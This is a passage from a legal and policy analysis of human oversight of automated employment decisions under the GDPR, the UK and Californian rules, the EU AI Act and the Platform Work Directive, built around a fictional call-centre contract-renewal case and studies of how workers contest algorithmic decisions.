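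EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) summarises its treatment of personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22. The May wording was only a draft, so the final position may not repeat it. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) expects that in February. For now, Article 22 applies unchanged.

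The package could also affect the right of access, which matters to workers whatever happens to Article 22. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might have used that to refuse an agent who wanted the attendance record for a dispute about the job. The Council of the EU's May draft instead requires the organisation to demonstrate abusive intent. However, one example in its recital is a request intended to harm a judicial procedure, which employers might try to extend to requests made during litigation.

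### Definitions in the UK and California

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement qualify.

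The UK also went further than the Commission proposed. Organisations may generally make significant automated decisions if they tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the outcome. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records. A British call centre could therefore automate renewals more easily than one in the EU, though it could still face the stricter limits if it used data on sickness absences.

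California's privacy regulator has written the most specific definition of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring and dismissal, must comply from 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

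| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the test | Guidance and court rulings | Statute, which ministers can supplement | Regulation |
| What the reviewer needs | Authority, competence, all the relevant data and actual influence | "Meaningful" involvement, judged partly by the extent of profiling | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of other relevant information, and authority |
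| Result if the review doesn't count | The employer needs an exception | The employer must provide safeguards | The employer must give notice, explain on request and sometimes offer an opt-out |

California's definition is the most useful to a manager because an employer can turn it into questions about a particular screen. If the screen shows a team leader "do not renew" without the score, the threshold or what they mean, the team leader can't interpret the output. A team leader who sees all of these but can't open the shift records or look up call types may be unable to analyse the other relevant information. The British wording would probably lead to similar answers, but an employer has to work them out.

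The Californian rules create the same incentive as the GDPR, since a review that meets the definition also removes the duty to explain the technology to the worker. However, the Californian test depends on what the reviewer knows, does and is allowed to do, while the SCHUFA test depends on how much the score influences the result. A team leader who carefully checks every file but follows the score in nearly every case would probably satisfy the Californian definition, but could leave the employer subject to Article 22 in the EU.

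## The EU AI Act and what an overseer must be able to do

Under the GDPR, a decision that a manager has really reviewed can fall outside Article 22, leaving the worker with fewer rights. The AI Act avoids this problem because its rules for high-risk systems depend on the system's purpose and apply whether or not a person makes the final decision. It also lists what the person overseeing such a system must be able to do. That list is the closest thing in EU law to a statement of what a manager needs, but it won't apply to employment software until 2 December 2027.

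### Which employment systems are high-risk

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is among the uses in Annex III of the Act. The employment uses are recruiting and selecting people; deciding on their terms of work, promotion or termination; allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits; and monitoring and evaluating their performance. High-risk systems are legal, but providers and employers must meet extra requirements. The provider makes the first assessment of whether a system is high-risk, based on the purpose stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

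The call centre's system very probably qualifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, count the non-renewal of a fixed-term contract as a termination when the decision is "AI driven". They also cover systems where a person formally makes the decision but relies significantly on the system's output. An employer could dispute how much its team leaders rely on the score, but this would help little, because estimating who will be a low performer is a way of evaluating performance, which the Act also treats as a high-risk use. A provider might do better to argue that a formula with three weights isn't an AI system. But the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, and a model that learned its weights from past cases probably does.

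Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that would otherwise be high-risk if the system has only a minor part in the decision. It must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result;
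- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The European Commission's examples of exempt tools include one that compiles attendance records into monthly reports without scoring anyone, and a writing assistant that polishes a promotion report after the manager has decided. A tool that only reminds a manager that a contract is about to end would also be exempt.

The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, so the call centre's system can't qualify. Even without profiling, the European Commission would not regard a specific recommendation about a case as preparatory. Splitting the software into parts would not make it exempt either, because the draft treats an attendance tool, the formula it feeds and a language model that writes up the result as one system. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU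 database.

The draft has no separate rule for a reviewer who can't in fact overturn the output. Under the draft, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so a provider can't escape the high-risk category by requiring someone to approve the result. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that sets drivers' pay on a ride-hailing platform, where human oversight exists formally but appeals rarely change anything. In another example, a person formally reviews background checks on applicants, but the system's output heavily influences who advances. The call centre's system is therefore high-risk whether or not the team leader is free to renew, though that freedom does affect whether the call centre meets its oversight duties.

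### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its fourth paragraph lists five abilities that the system must give the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table shows what information the overseer at the call centre needs for each ability.

| Ability | Information from the provider | Information from the employer |
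|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice faults | The three features, error rates, and the kinds of agent the model scores badly | Which agents handle which calls, and how other teams score |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Past cases in which the recommendation was wrong | How often team leaders agree with the system, and how many planted errors they catch |
| Interpret the output correctly | What 0.68 estimates, how each feature counted, and where the labels came from | The threshold, the reason for it, and the records behind the inputs |
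| Disregard, override or reverse the output | How to enter a different decision | Who may do so, and what happens to them afterwards |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | How to halt it, and what happens to unfinished cases | Who may order a halt, and what happens to contracts that are about to end |

The agent who handles complaints would benefit from a team leader who knows the system's limits. A team leader who knows that the model has no feature for call type can see that the 9.4-minute figure needs a second look. The false absences are harder to fit under this ability, because Article 14 refers to "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and a formula that correctly processes a false number is working as designed.

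One could argue instead that the false absences come under interpretation, because nobody can correctly interpret 0.68 without knowing whether the 11 days of absence are real. This reading is sensible but perhaps generous, since the wording concerns the meaning of the output and mentions "interpretation tools and methods". A provider could reply that its bar chart is such a tool. Article 14 may therefore not require the screen to show the shift records, the evidence the team leader most needs to save this agent's contract.

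The Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to over-rely on the system, but it doesn't require evidence that they resist it. A one-sentence warning on the screen might be enough to comply, although the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study received a similar warning and still followed the biased system as often as the fair one.

The power to override is broader, because it applies "in any particular situation". But Article 14 doesn't mention reasons, so a team leader who renews on a hunch has fully used this power. Contesting the recommendation would require more, such as a way to correct the absence figure and rerun the formula, which none of the five abilities clearly includes.

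The Act requires that when an overseer stops the system, it halts "in a safe state", but it isn't obvious what that means for contract renewals. A fixed-term contract ends on its date whether or not the software is running. If a team leader halts the system because they suspect faults in the attendance data, this doesn't protect anyone unless the employer also extends the contracts in the meantime.

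### What the provider and the employer each owe

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups, the input data the system needs, and information that helps the employer interpret and explain the output. The call centre would therefore learn from good instructions that the model does not take call type into account.

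Under Article 26, the employer has to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also has to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. Before using the system at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

Input data are the weak point in this division of work. The provider knows the formula best but has never seen the shift records. The employer must ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them, but Article 26 doesn't require them to be accurate. The GDPR does require personal data to be accurate, so the false absences breach the GDPR but perhaps not the AI Act.

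The provider can remedy this fairly simply in its instructions for use. Article 14(3) lets the provider identify oversight measures for the employer to carry out, and Article 26 obliges the employer to follow the instructions. If the provider writes "compare absences with shift records before relying on the score", the employer is legally required to make that comparison. Providers may be reluctant to make their product look like it requires extra work, so an employer that wants this instruction should probably ask for it before buying.

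An employer can also take on the provider's duties. Suppose the call centre uses a general chatbot to recommend renewals, although the chatbot's provider has clearly excluded such uses. According to the European Commission, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations. The call centre would then have to write the instructions for a model it can't inspect. The original provider normally has to describe the system's known limitations and failures to the call centre. Under the 2026 amendment, it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

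### The person who signs and the person who oversees

The abilities in Article 14 apply to whoever the employer assigns to oversight, who may not be the team leader. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a person "in the loop" if the process can't produce a decision without them, and "on the loop" if the process would run without them but they can step in and change it. The team leader is in the loop because no letter goes out without their signature. Baum and Laux argue that human oversight always means being on the loop, and that it requires someone who is prepared to monitor the system and able to reduce its risks substantially. By that definition, a team leader who approves forty recommendations unread is not overseeing the system.

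They conclude that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, which, as worded, depends only on whether a person took part. The difference is smaller in practice because regulators and courts already consider whether that person had actual influence. Their separation of decision-maker and overseer also fits the Act imperfectly. Article 14 specifically mentions systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers, which suggests that lawmakers expected the decision-maker to be an overseer too.

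Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn of conflicts of interest and over-reliance. A team leader who has to finish forty renewals has a reason not to find problems with them. Baum and Laux suggest adding independent overseers who look at patterns across cases, or designing the system to show where the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

If the overseer and the decision-maker can be different people, the call centre could name an analyst at head office as the overseer, give the analyst all the information in the table, and show the team leader only "do not renew". It might then claim to comply, although the team leader, who decides about the agent, would have none of the five abilities. The best reply to that claim is that an analyst who never sees individual cases can't override the output in any particular situation.

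### Whether an uninformed manager can explain the decision

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to the affected worker rather than the overseer. It applies when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the worker considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The worker can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

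This right covers decisions in which a manager took part, so it could apply where a real human review takes a decision outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. An employer might also argue that a manager who checked everything and reached an independent view didn't decide "on the basis of" the output. That argument would be hard to sustain if the manager saw the recommendation before forming a view and then agreed with it.

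A team leader who lacks the abilities in Article 14 can give only part of this explanation. They can describe the system's role accurately by saying, "The software recommended against renewal and I approved it." But if they never saw the three features or the threshold, they can't state the main elements of the decision, except by repeating the recommendation.

The duty falls on the employer, so someone other than the team leader could write the explanation. An HR officer with the provider's instructions could list the inputs and say that 0.68 exceeded 0.60. If the team leader simply adopted the recommendation, this would be truthful, but it would also be evidence that nobody exercised the oversight that Article 14 is meant to make possible. If the team leader did have reasons, only the team leader knows them, and the officer would be guessing. The employer therefore can't reliably comply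 with Article 86 unless the person who decided understood the output and recorded why he or she accepted it.

Meeting Article 14 isn't enough either. A team leader could understand the system perfectly, check the file and remember nothing about it three months later. The Act requires logs of the system's operation, but those don't record a manager's reasons.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

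These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of them. This law is separate from the pending changes to the GDPR. According to the law firm Cooley, it was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

| Provision | Applies to employment systems from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
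| High-risk classification (Article 6), instructions (13), oversight (14) and employers' duties (26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation for the affected worker (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

The amendment postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it keeps the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. One reading is that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Another is that Annex III already identifies the systems and lawmakers chose not to delay this right. The recitals slightly support the second reading, because they attribute the delay to late standards and late national authorities, and an employer needs no technical standard to tell an agent why the contract ended.

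However, under the transitional rule in the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every employment system now in use from both Article 86 and the postponed duties. The law firm Orrick describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering the high-risk requirements. The literal reading seems slightly stronger, so an agent who requests an explanation today would do better to rely on the GDPR where it applies.

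The same rule may matter well after 2027 because, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council, it depends on when the provider first sold that type and model. In 2029, a call centre could buy a new copy of a system first sold in 2026 and have no duties under Articles 14 and 26, as long as the design stays the same. It isn't clear whether retraining the formula on new data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

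Until then, the Act's main training duty for team leaders is Article 4, which the amendment weakened. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to "support the development" of it, and needn't guarantee any specific level for any individual. The recitals say the old duty was unsuitable for some companies and a burden on small ones. Authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. But an employer has probably done enough if it offers everyone a short online course, which is unlikely to mention that the model ignores call type.

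### Whether anyone can test for effective oversight

The Act requires systems that people can oversee effectively, but it doesn't define "effectively". Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. A checklist is easy to use, but a company could satisfy every item while its overseers miss most errors. The auditor could instead observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. This gives evidence of whether oversight is effective, but it needs people who can run such studies, and the results may not apply in another workplace or after a software update.

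They warn that without testable standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company can justify its choices afterwards. This concern is greater for employment systems because no outside body checks them in advance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require such a check, so the provider of a renewal system judges for itself whether people can oversee it effectively.

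The Act's design reflects the opposing view, that oversight should vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Langer and colleagues concede much of this. Overseeing an autonomous vehicle takes sustained attention, while overseeing hiring may take training in ethical reasoning. So no single requirement for the number of errors caught would suit both. A strict test could also discourage small companies from using AI. On this view, the law should state the aim and leave the details to technical standards, which experts can revise more easily than legislation.

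The standards, however, are late. In 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were working on a trustworthiness framework that would cover oversight, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, was at the committee-draft stage. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council still gave the delay as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties. The European Commission also has to issue guidelines on the requirements and on employers' duties, separate from its draft on classification. The flexible approach may turn out well, but so far the duties lack the standards that were supposed to make them precise.

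Even a good standard would mostly concern the product. It could require the screen to show the inputs and the threshold, but it couldn't ensure that a team leader has more than three minutes per renewal. That time depends on each employer, which is a reason to test oversight in the workplace.

Such a test needn't be very expensive. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. At the call centre, the 20 practice files with five false absences would be enough. A team leader who notices only half of such errors would still catch at least four of the five about 19% of the time, so one person's result is weak evidence of their ability. But ten team leaders would see 50 faulty files in total, and at the same detection rate they would almost never catch 40 or more. The call centre would then have good evidence about its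 screen and its procedures, even if it couldn't rank its managers.

Nobody has decided whether catching 40 out of 50 would be enough, and the right figure probably varies between uses. A standard could leave the pass mark open and still require the employer to run the test and show the results to the authorities. That would preserve most of the flexibility and make it much harder to call an untested arrangement effective.

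## When a worker objects and the manager must answer

Team leaders who catch 40 of 50 planted errors still miss ten. When a manager misses an error in a real file, the worker who gets the letter may be the first to notice. Suppose the team leader has accepted the recommendation, and the agent has learned that the contract will end in four weeks. The agent replies that the recorded absences are wrong and that complaint calls take longer than ordinary ones. To answer, the team leader needs several things that the first decision didn't require.

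### From the letter to the reply

The agent can make these points only if the letter contained something to dispute. An agent who learns only that the company isn't renewing the contract may wrongly guess that a customer complained, and respond to that instead. The company therefore has to disclose in the letter that software made a recommendation, list the figures the software used, and include a contact person and a deadline for replying.

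The employer then has to collect the agent's account in a form that someone can check. It should ask which recorded figures are wrong and what the record leaves out. If it asked only about wrong figures, it would learn about the absences but not the complaints queue.

The agent should only have to name the disputed days, not prove that the absences are false, because the company has the shift records and the agent may have only a calendar and a rough memory. But often only the worker knows the reason for a genuine absence. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, recall a 2020 Bologna court ruling against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system had cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. An agent who was ill may prefer to tell HR, which can instruct the team leader to leave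 out certain days without giving the reason.

To review the decision again, the team leader needs the file as it stood on the day of signing: the inputs, the model version, the threshold, the recommendation and any notes. If the provider has since retrained the model, running it again gives a new score but doesn't show what went wrong with the old one. The notes matter most. If they record that the team leader compared the absences with the shifts, that check failed and someone has to find out why. Without notes, the team leader can't honestly tell the agent that anyone considered the point before.

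The team leader can then check the disputed days one by one. Once the shift records show that five are false, the recommendation changes, and the agent doesn't have to wait for the other three to be checked. If fewer than five are false, the team leader has to judge whether the complaints queue justifies renewal. That requires figures for other complaint handlers, which nobody looked up the first time.

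The reply should deal with each point separately. For the absences, it might read: "The shift records show that you worked on eight of the 11 days. We have corrected this and will renew your contract." A refusal needs as much detail, including which records the team leader checked, why those records didn't change the decision, and where the agent can take the objection next. An assurance that the company has considered all comments doesn't answer the agent's objection, because the company could send it in reply to any other.

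If the objection succeeds, the employer has to withdraw the letter and correct the attendance record, or the same 11 days will count against the agent next year. It should also check whether the fault affected colleagues who didn't object. If the agent has already left, the employer may have to offer the job back or pay compensation.

Many complaints may be justified, even if an employer thinks most are unfounded and not worth this much work. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports and concern apps rather than call centres, but they suggest that a company that rejects almost every objection should examine how it reviews them.

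### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, already requires most of these steps for people who get work through digital platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Alvarado notes in *EU Platform Work Directive* that the directive applies to work done in the EU wherever the platform is based. Its main rules on explanation and review protect self-employed people as well as employees.

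| Stage | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Before work starts, and before relevant changes (Article 9) | Tell workers which automated systems monitor them or affect decisions, what data and main criteria these use, and how much each criterion counts |
| While the system is in use (Article 10) | Provide enough competent people to oversee it, and evaluate its effects at least every two years with workers' representatives |
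| When deciding to suspend or end an account or contract (Articles 10 and 11) | Have a person take the decision, and give written reasons no later than the day it takes effect |
| When a worker asks about a decision (Article 11) | Explain it in plain language, and provide a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons |
| When a worker requests a review (Article 11) | Send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks |
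| When a decision has infringed the worker's rights (Article 11) | Correct it within two weeks at most or, if that is impossible, pay compensation, and take steps to prevent a repeat |

The Directive's rights to an explanation and a review cover decisions that a system takes or *supports*. The platform owes the worker an explanation and a reply in either case, so it gains nothing by arguing about how much the manager contributed. Under the GDPR, however, a manager's real review can end the worker's right to an explanation of the software's logic.

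The Directive also protects the staff who oversee these systems. They must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for this work. This addresses the fear of consequences that kept some Polish job advisers from overriding their algorithm. But the protection covers only the people the platform assigns to oversight, and a manager who merely signs decisions may not be one of them. It would also be hard to prove that a disappointing appraisal was punishment for overrides.

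A courier may receive the reasons on the day the account closes, ask for a review that evening and wait two weeks for the reply, with no income from the app in the meantime. The duty to correct a decision applies only if it infringed the worker's rights. A false record would probably count as an infringement, since the GDPR requires accurate data, but a harsh threshold that breaks no law might not.

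A directive binds governments, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country has written it into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to Haász's summary of reporting by the news site EUobserver, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

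*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, an EUobserver report (Stawiska, 2026), mentions unions' warnings that other countries plan to weaken existing labour law. The European Trade Union Confederation had already warned in a guide for its members (ETUC, 2026) that poor implementation could produce "empty rights on paper". Couriers in the remaining 23 countries still have other protections. For example, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. But a courier in Berlin can't yet count on a written reply within two weeks.

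### What the Quality Jobs Act might add

The call-centre agent is an ordinary employee, so the Directive wouldn't help even in Italy. Aloisi and De Stefano want the EU to extend similar protection to all workers through the Quality Jobs Act, which the European Commission has been preparing. They ask for an enforceable right to independent human review, a duty to suspend harmful systems, and a rule that employers remain responsible when they buy their software from someone else.

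On 9 December 2026, the press reported on leaked drafts of a proposal that the Commission planned to adopt on 15 December. A draft described in Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) would forbid algorithms from firing workers and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm. Another draft, described in Stanciuc's *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (2026), would have member states keep employers' use of algorithmic management proportionate and consult unions and employers' groups. The drafts differ on some points, including exemptions from a ban on using AI to analyse workers' brain data. The Commission can still change the text, and the European Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on it.

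A ban on firing by algorithm would do little for this agent, because a team leader signed the letter. It's also unclear whether letting a contract lapse would count as firing. The unions' right to request a review looks more useful, because a union could ask why the whole complaints team scores badly. But for a single worker with a false attendance record, the Directive's two-week deadline for a written reply would be the most useful provision to copy. The GDPR normally allows an employer a month to answer a request for correction, and this agent has four weeks left.

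### How much to tell the worker

Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, wants platforms to give workers specific, personal reasons. On this view, a rider who loses access to an app needs to know what counted against them in that decision, not just how the app rates riders in general.

An experiment with 1,107 food-delivery workers in China seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers varied the explanations in two ways, according to their own account, *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, in the Journal of Management Studies. Each explanation was either local, about the worker's own case, or global, about how the system works for everyone. It was also either counterfactual or factual, with factual explanations giving the causes of the actual outcome. Local explanations and counterfactual explanations each made workers more willing to accept the AI's decisions. When an explanation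 was both, acceptance fell, which the researchers attribute to overload. Workers also saw the platform as less fair, according to Macquarie University's *TMI AI* (2026).

The finding conflicts with Privacy International's demand less than it seems to, because specific reasons worked well by themselves and problems arose when hypothetical alternatives were added.

The experiment also measured acceptance, but a worker whose record is false ought not to accept the decision. The researchers illustrate their advice with a rider called Alex, whose rating has dropped. They recommend telling him to accept his next two orders within 30 seconds, and advise against telling him that his delays in the downtown zone rose by 15% relative to the average. The recommended message offers recourse and is probably the better one for a rider. But if the app had recorded someone else's delays as his, only the message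 about delays would give him a chance to notice.

The researchers argue that an explanation too complex to absorb at a red light is too complex for the job. That is reasonable for messages during a shift, but workers don't have to write their objections while driving. A platform could immediately send one specific reason and a contact, then supply the full record and the alternatives on request. Under the Directive, workers similarly get general information about the systems in concise form first and in detail on request. The experiment didn't test this sequence. The call centre's agent reads the letter at home and has weeks to respond, so three figures and one counterfactual are unlikely to be too much.

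Interviews about contesting decisions suggest that choosing a written explanation is only part of the problem. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and whose knowledge of AI varied. They presented a system that Amsterdam had designed to estimate whether a reported address was an illegal holiday let, and asked participants to imagine that it had flagged them. Participants described what they would contest, how they would phrase their objection and what information they would need.

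The homeowners wanted information that helped them understand the decision and act on it, but they also wanted to discuss it with officials and outside advisers. They asked for help making their case, both from the organisation and from other people in the same position, and they wanted to know who was responsible for what. They were imagining a dispute with a city, and a worker afraid of losing their job may be more reluctant to call anyone. Still, the results support the Directive's requirement for a contact person. The agent could learn in a two-minute conversation that the model does not take call type into account, which might never occur to someone reading a list of figures.

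### What job applicants value

Job applicants have less contact with the employer than existing staff do, and often have no one to ask. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each of 1,919 American job seekers made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems differed in who decided, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a person, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent audit for bias. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system.

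| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal to a person after rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

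The researchers wanted to know whether people value an appeal because it corrects mistakes. If so, people should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. Among 100 qualified applicants, the system wrongly rejects 30 at the highest error rate and 10 at the lowest. But people valued the appeal about the same in both cases, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three percentage points. They take this as a sign that people value being able to appeal partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect.

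Participants chose between descriptions that didn't reveal how often appeals succeeded, so some may not have considered the connection. Whatever the reason, an employer can't infer from applicants' approval that its appeals work. Wang and colleagues cite older research in which people judged a procedure fairer when they could speak, even if it was too late to affect the outcome. A call centre could therefore please its staff with a review that never changes anything. To find out whether its reviews correct mistakes, it would have to track what happens to objections and include some test objections whose correct outcomes it already knows.

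Human involvement had a less consistent effect in an earlier study of loan decisions. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, found that explanations and appeals made the process seem fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did. A follow-up did find a positive effect of oversight, and showed that people's views also depended on who the decision-maker was, what kind of model they used and where the data came from. In Wang's experiment a person made the final decision, and people may care more about that than about having someone watch the system.

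### Who should take the second look

The Directive requires a review but doesn't require a different person to do it. The agent's objection could therefore go back to the team leader who signed the letter, who would then have to admit to approving a false record. Even without fear of blame, people can become attached to a judgement they have worked on, as the student experiment by Spillner and colleagues suggested.

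However, the team leader knows the work. An impartial reviewer at head office who has never heard a complaint call may find 9.4 minutes excessive and uphold the decision. An independent review also achieves little if the reviewer sees the same screen. Suppose each of two managers misses half of all false absence records. If their mistakes are unrelated, only a quarter of the false records get past both. But if both look only at the total of 11 days, they will miss the same records, and half will still get through.

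An independent reviewer should be someone who took no part in the first decision and doesn't report to the person who made it. The reviewer should read the agent's account and the shift records before seeing the recommendation. The team leader can contribute a written statement about the work, and the agent should be able to answer it.

Independent review takes time, and it may not be what affected people care about most. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lyons and others in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who conducted it. The call centre could save time by letting the team leader grant an objection immediately but having someone else review every proposed refusal. The false absences would then take a day to fix. A team leader might grant a friend's objection too easily, so head office should check a sample of the objections granted.

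Unlike a reviewer, workers' representatives can help an agent who is afraid to object or doesn't know what to ask for, which is the support Yurrita's participants wanted. Under the Directive, they can also request a review on a platform worker's behalf. But they can't replace a reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, because they aren't neutral, many workplaces don't have them, and an agent may not want a colleague to see health records.

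Representatives may have more influence before any dispute begins. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real say if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed, and they want collective bargaining to cover its design. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. At the call centre, representatives could negotiate who hears objections, how quickly the company must reply, and whether contracts continue until it does. They could also collect the replies. If six complaint handlers object to their handling times and each gets a separate reply, a representative who reads all six can ask the company why the model has no feature for call type.

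## A complete explanation for one decision

The agent would not have had to object if the team leader had found the false absences before signing. The table shows an explanation, filled in for this agent, that would have let the team leader find them. The dates and past results are new fictional details.

| Item | What the team leader reads |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and its role | Do not renew. This is advice, and the team leader decides. 14 of the 40 agents due for renewal got the same advice. |
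| What the model predicts | A probability of 0.68 that a supervisor would rate this agent a low performer. Nobody has compared such ratings with an independent measure of the work. |
| Inputs, with source and date | Handling time: 9.4 minutes (phone system, January to May). Absence: 11 days (attendance system, 1 June, with the 11 dates beside the agent's shifts). Quality: 82 points (20 marked calls, January to May). |
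| What moved the score | Compared with the team average, long calls raised it most, absence about half as much, and quality slightly. |
| What would reverse the recommendation | 8.5 minutes per call, 6 days of absence or 89 quality points. The team leader can enter other values and rerun the model. |
| Threshold | 0.60. The head of operations chose it on the view that losing a good agent is 1.5 times as bad as keeping a weak one. |
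| Reliability in similar cases | Before buying the system, the company renewed 40 agents who would have scored between 0.60 and 0.75, and 27 became low performers. Among the 10 of them who handled complaints, 4 did. Of 20 equally accurate models, 13 flag this agent. |
| Relevant facts the model leaves out | Type of call, reasons for absence, recent training. Do you know anything about this agent's figures that the system doesn't include? |
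| Why each factor may count | The renewal policy treats handling time and quality as measures of the work, and absence as a measure of reliability. It excludes protected leave and disability-related absence, which HR has to check. |
| How to override | Choose "renew", or "pause" to extend the contract by a month, and give a reason by 30 June. The contract ends on 31 July. The log keeps the inputs, score, tests, decision and reason. |

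The count of 14 out of 40 follows Privacy International's demand that companies disclose how many workers fall into each risk category. When a platform suspends someone for faking their location, Privacy International also wants it to say whether others nearby reported technical problems with the app's location data. The call centre could similarly show how many absence records it has corrected this year.

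### Who supplies each item, and what supports it

| Item | Ground it serves | Supplier | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its role | All, by showing what there is to contest | Employer | Law |
| What the model predicts | Poor stand-in for performance | Provider and employer | Law for the meaning of the score, argument for the comparison with real performance |
| Inputs, with source and date | Wrong input value | Employer | Law in part, argument for showing the shift records |
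| What moved the score | Inadmissible factor, overlooked fact | Provider | Law in part, mixed experiments |
| What would reverse it | Wrong input value | Provider | Argument |
| Threshold | Badly chosen threshold | Whoever set it, here the employer | Argument |
| Reliability in similar cases | Disagreement among models, overlooked fact | Provider for the models, employer for past results | Law for known error rates, argument for the agreement figure |
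| Facts the model leaves out | Overlooked fact | Provider for the list, team leader and agent for the facts | Law for known limits, some experimental support for the question |
| Why each factor may count | Inadmissible factor | Employer, with HR | Argument |
| How to override | All | Provider and employer | Law for the power to override and the log, argument for the reasons and deadline |

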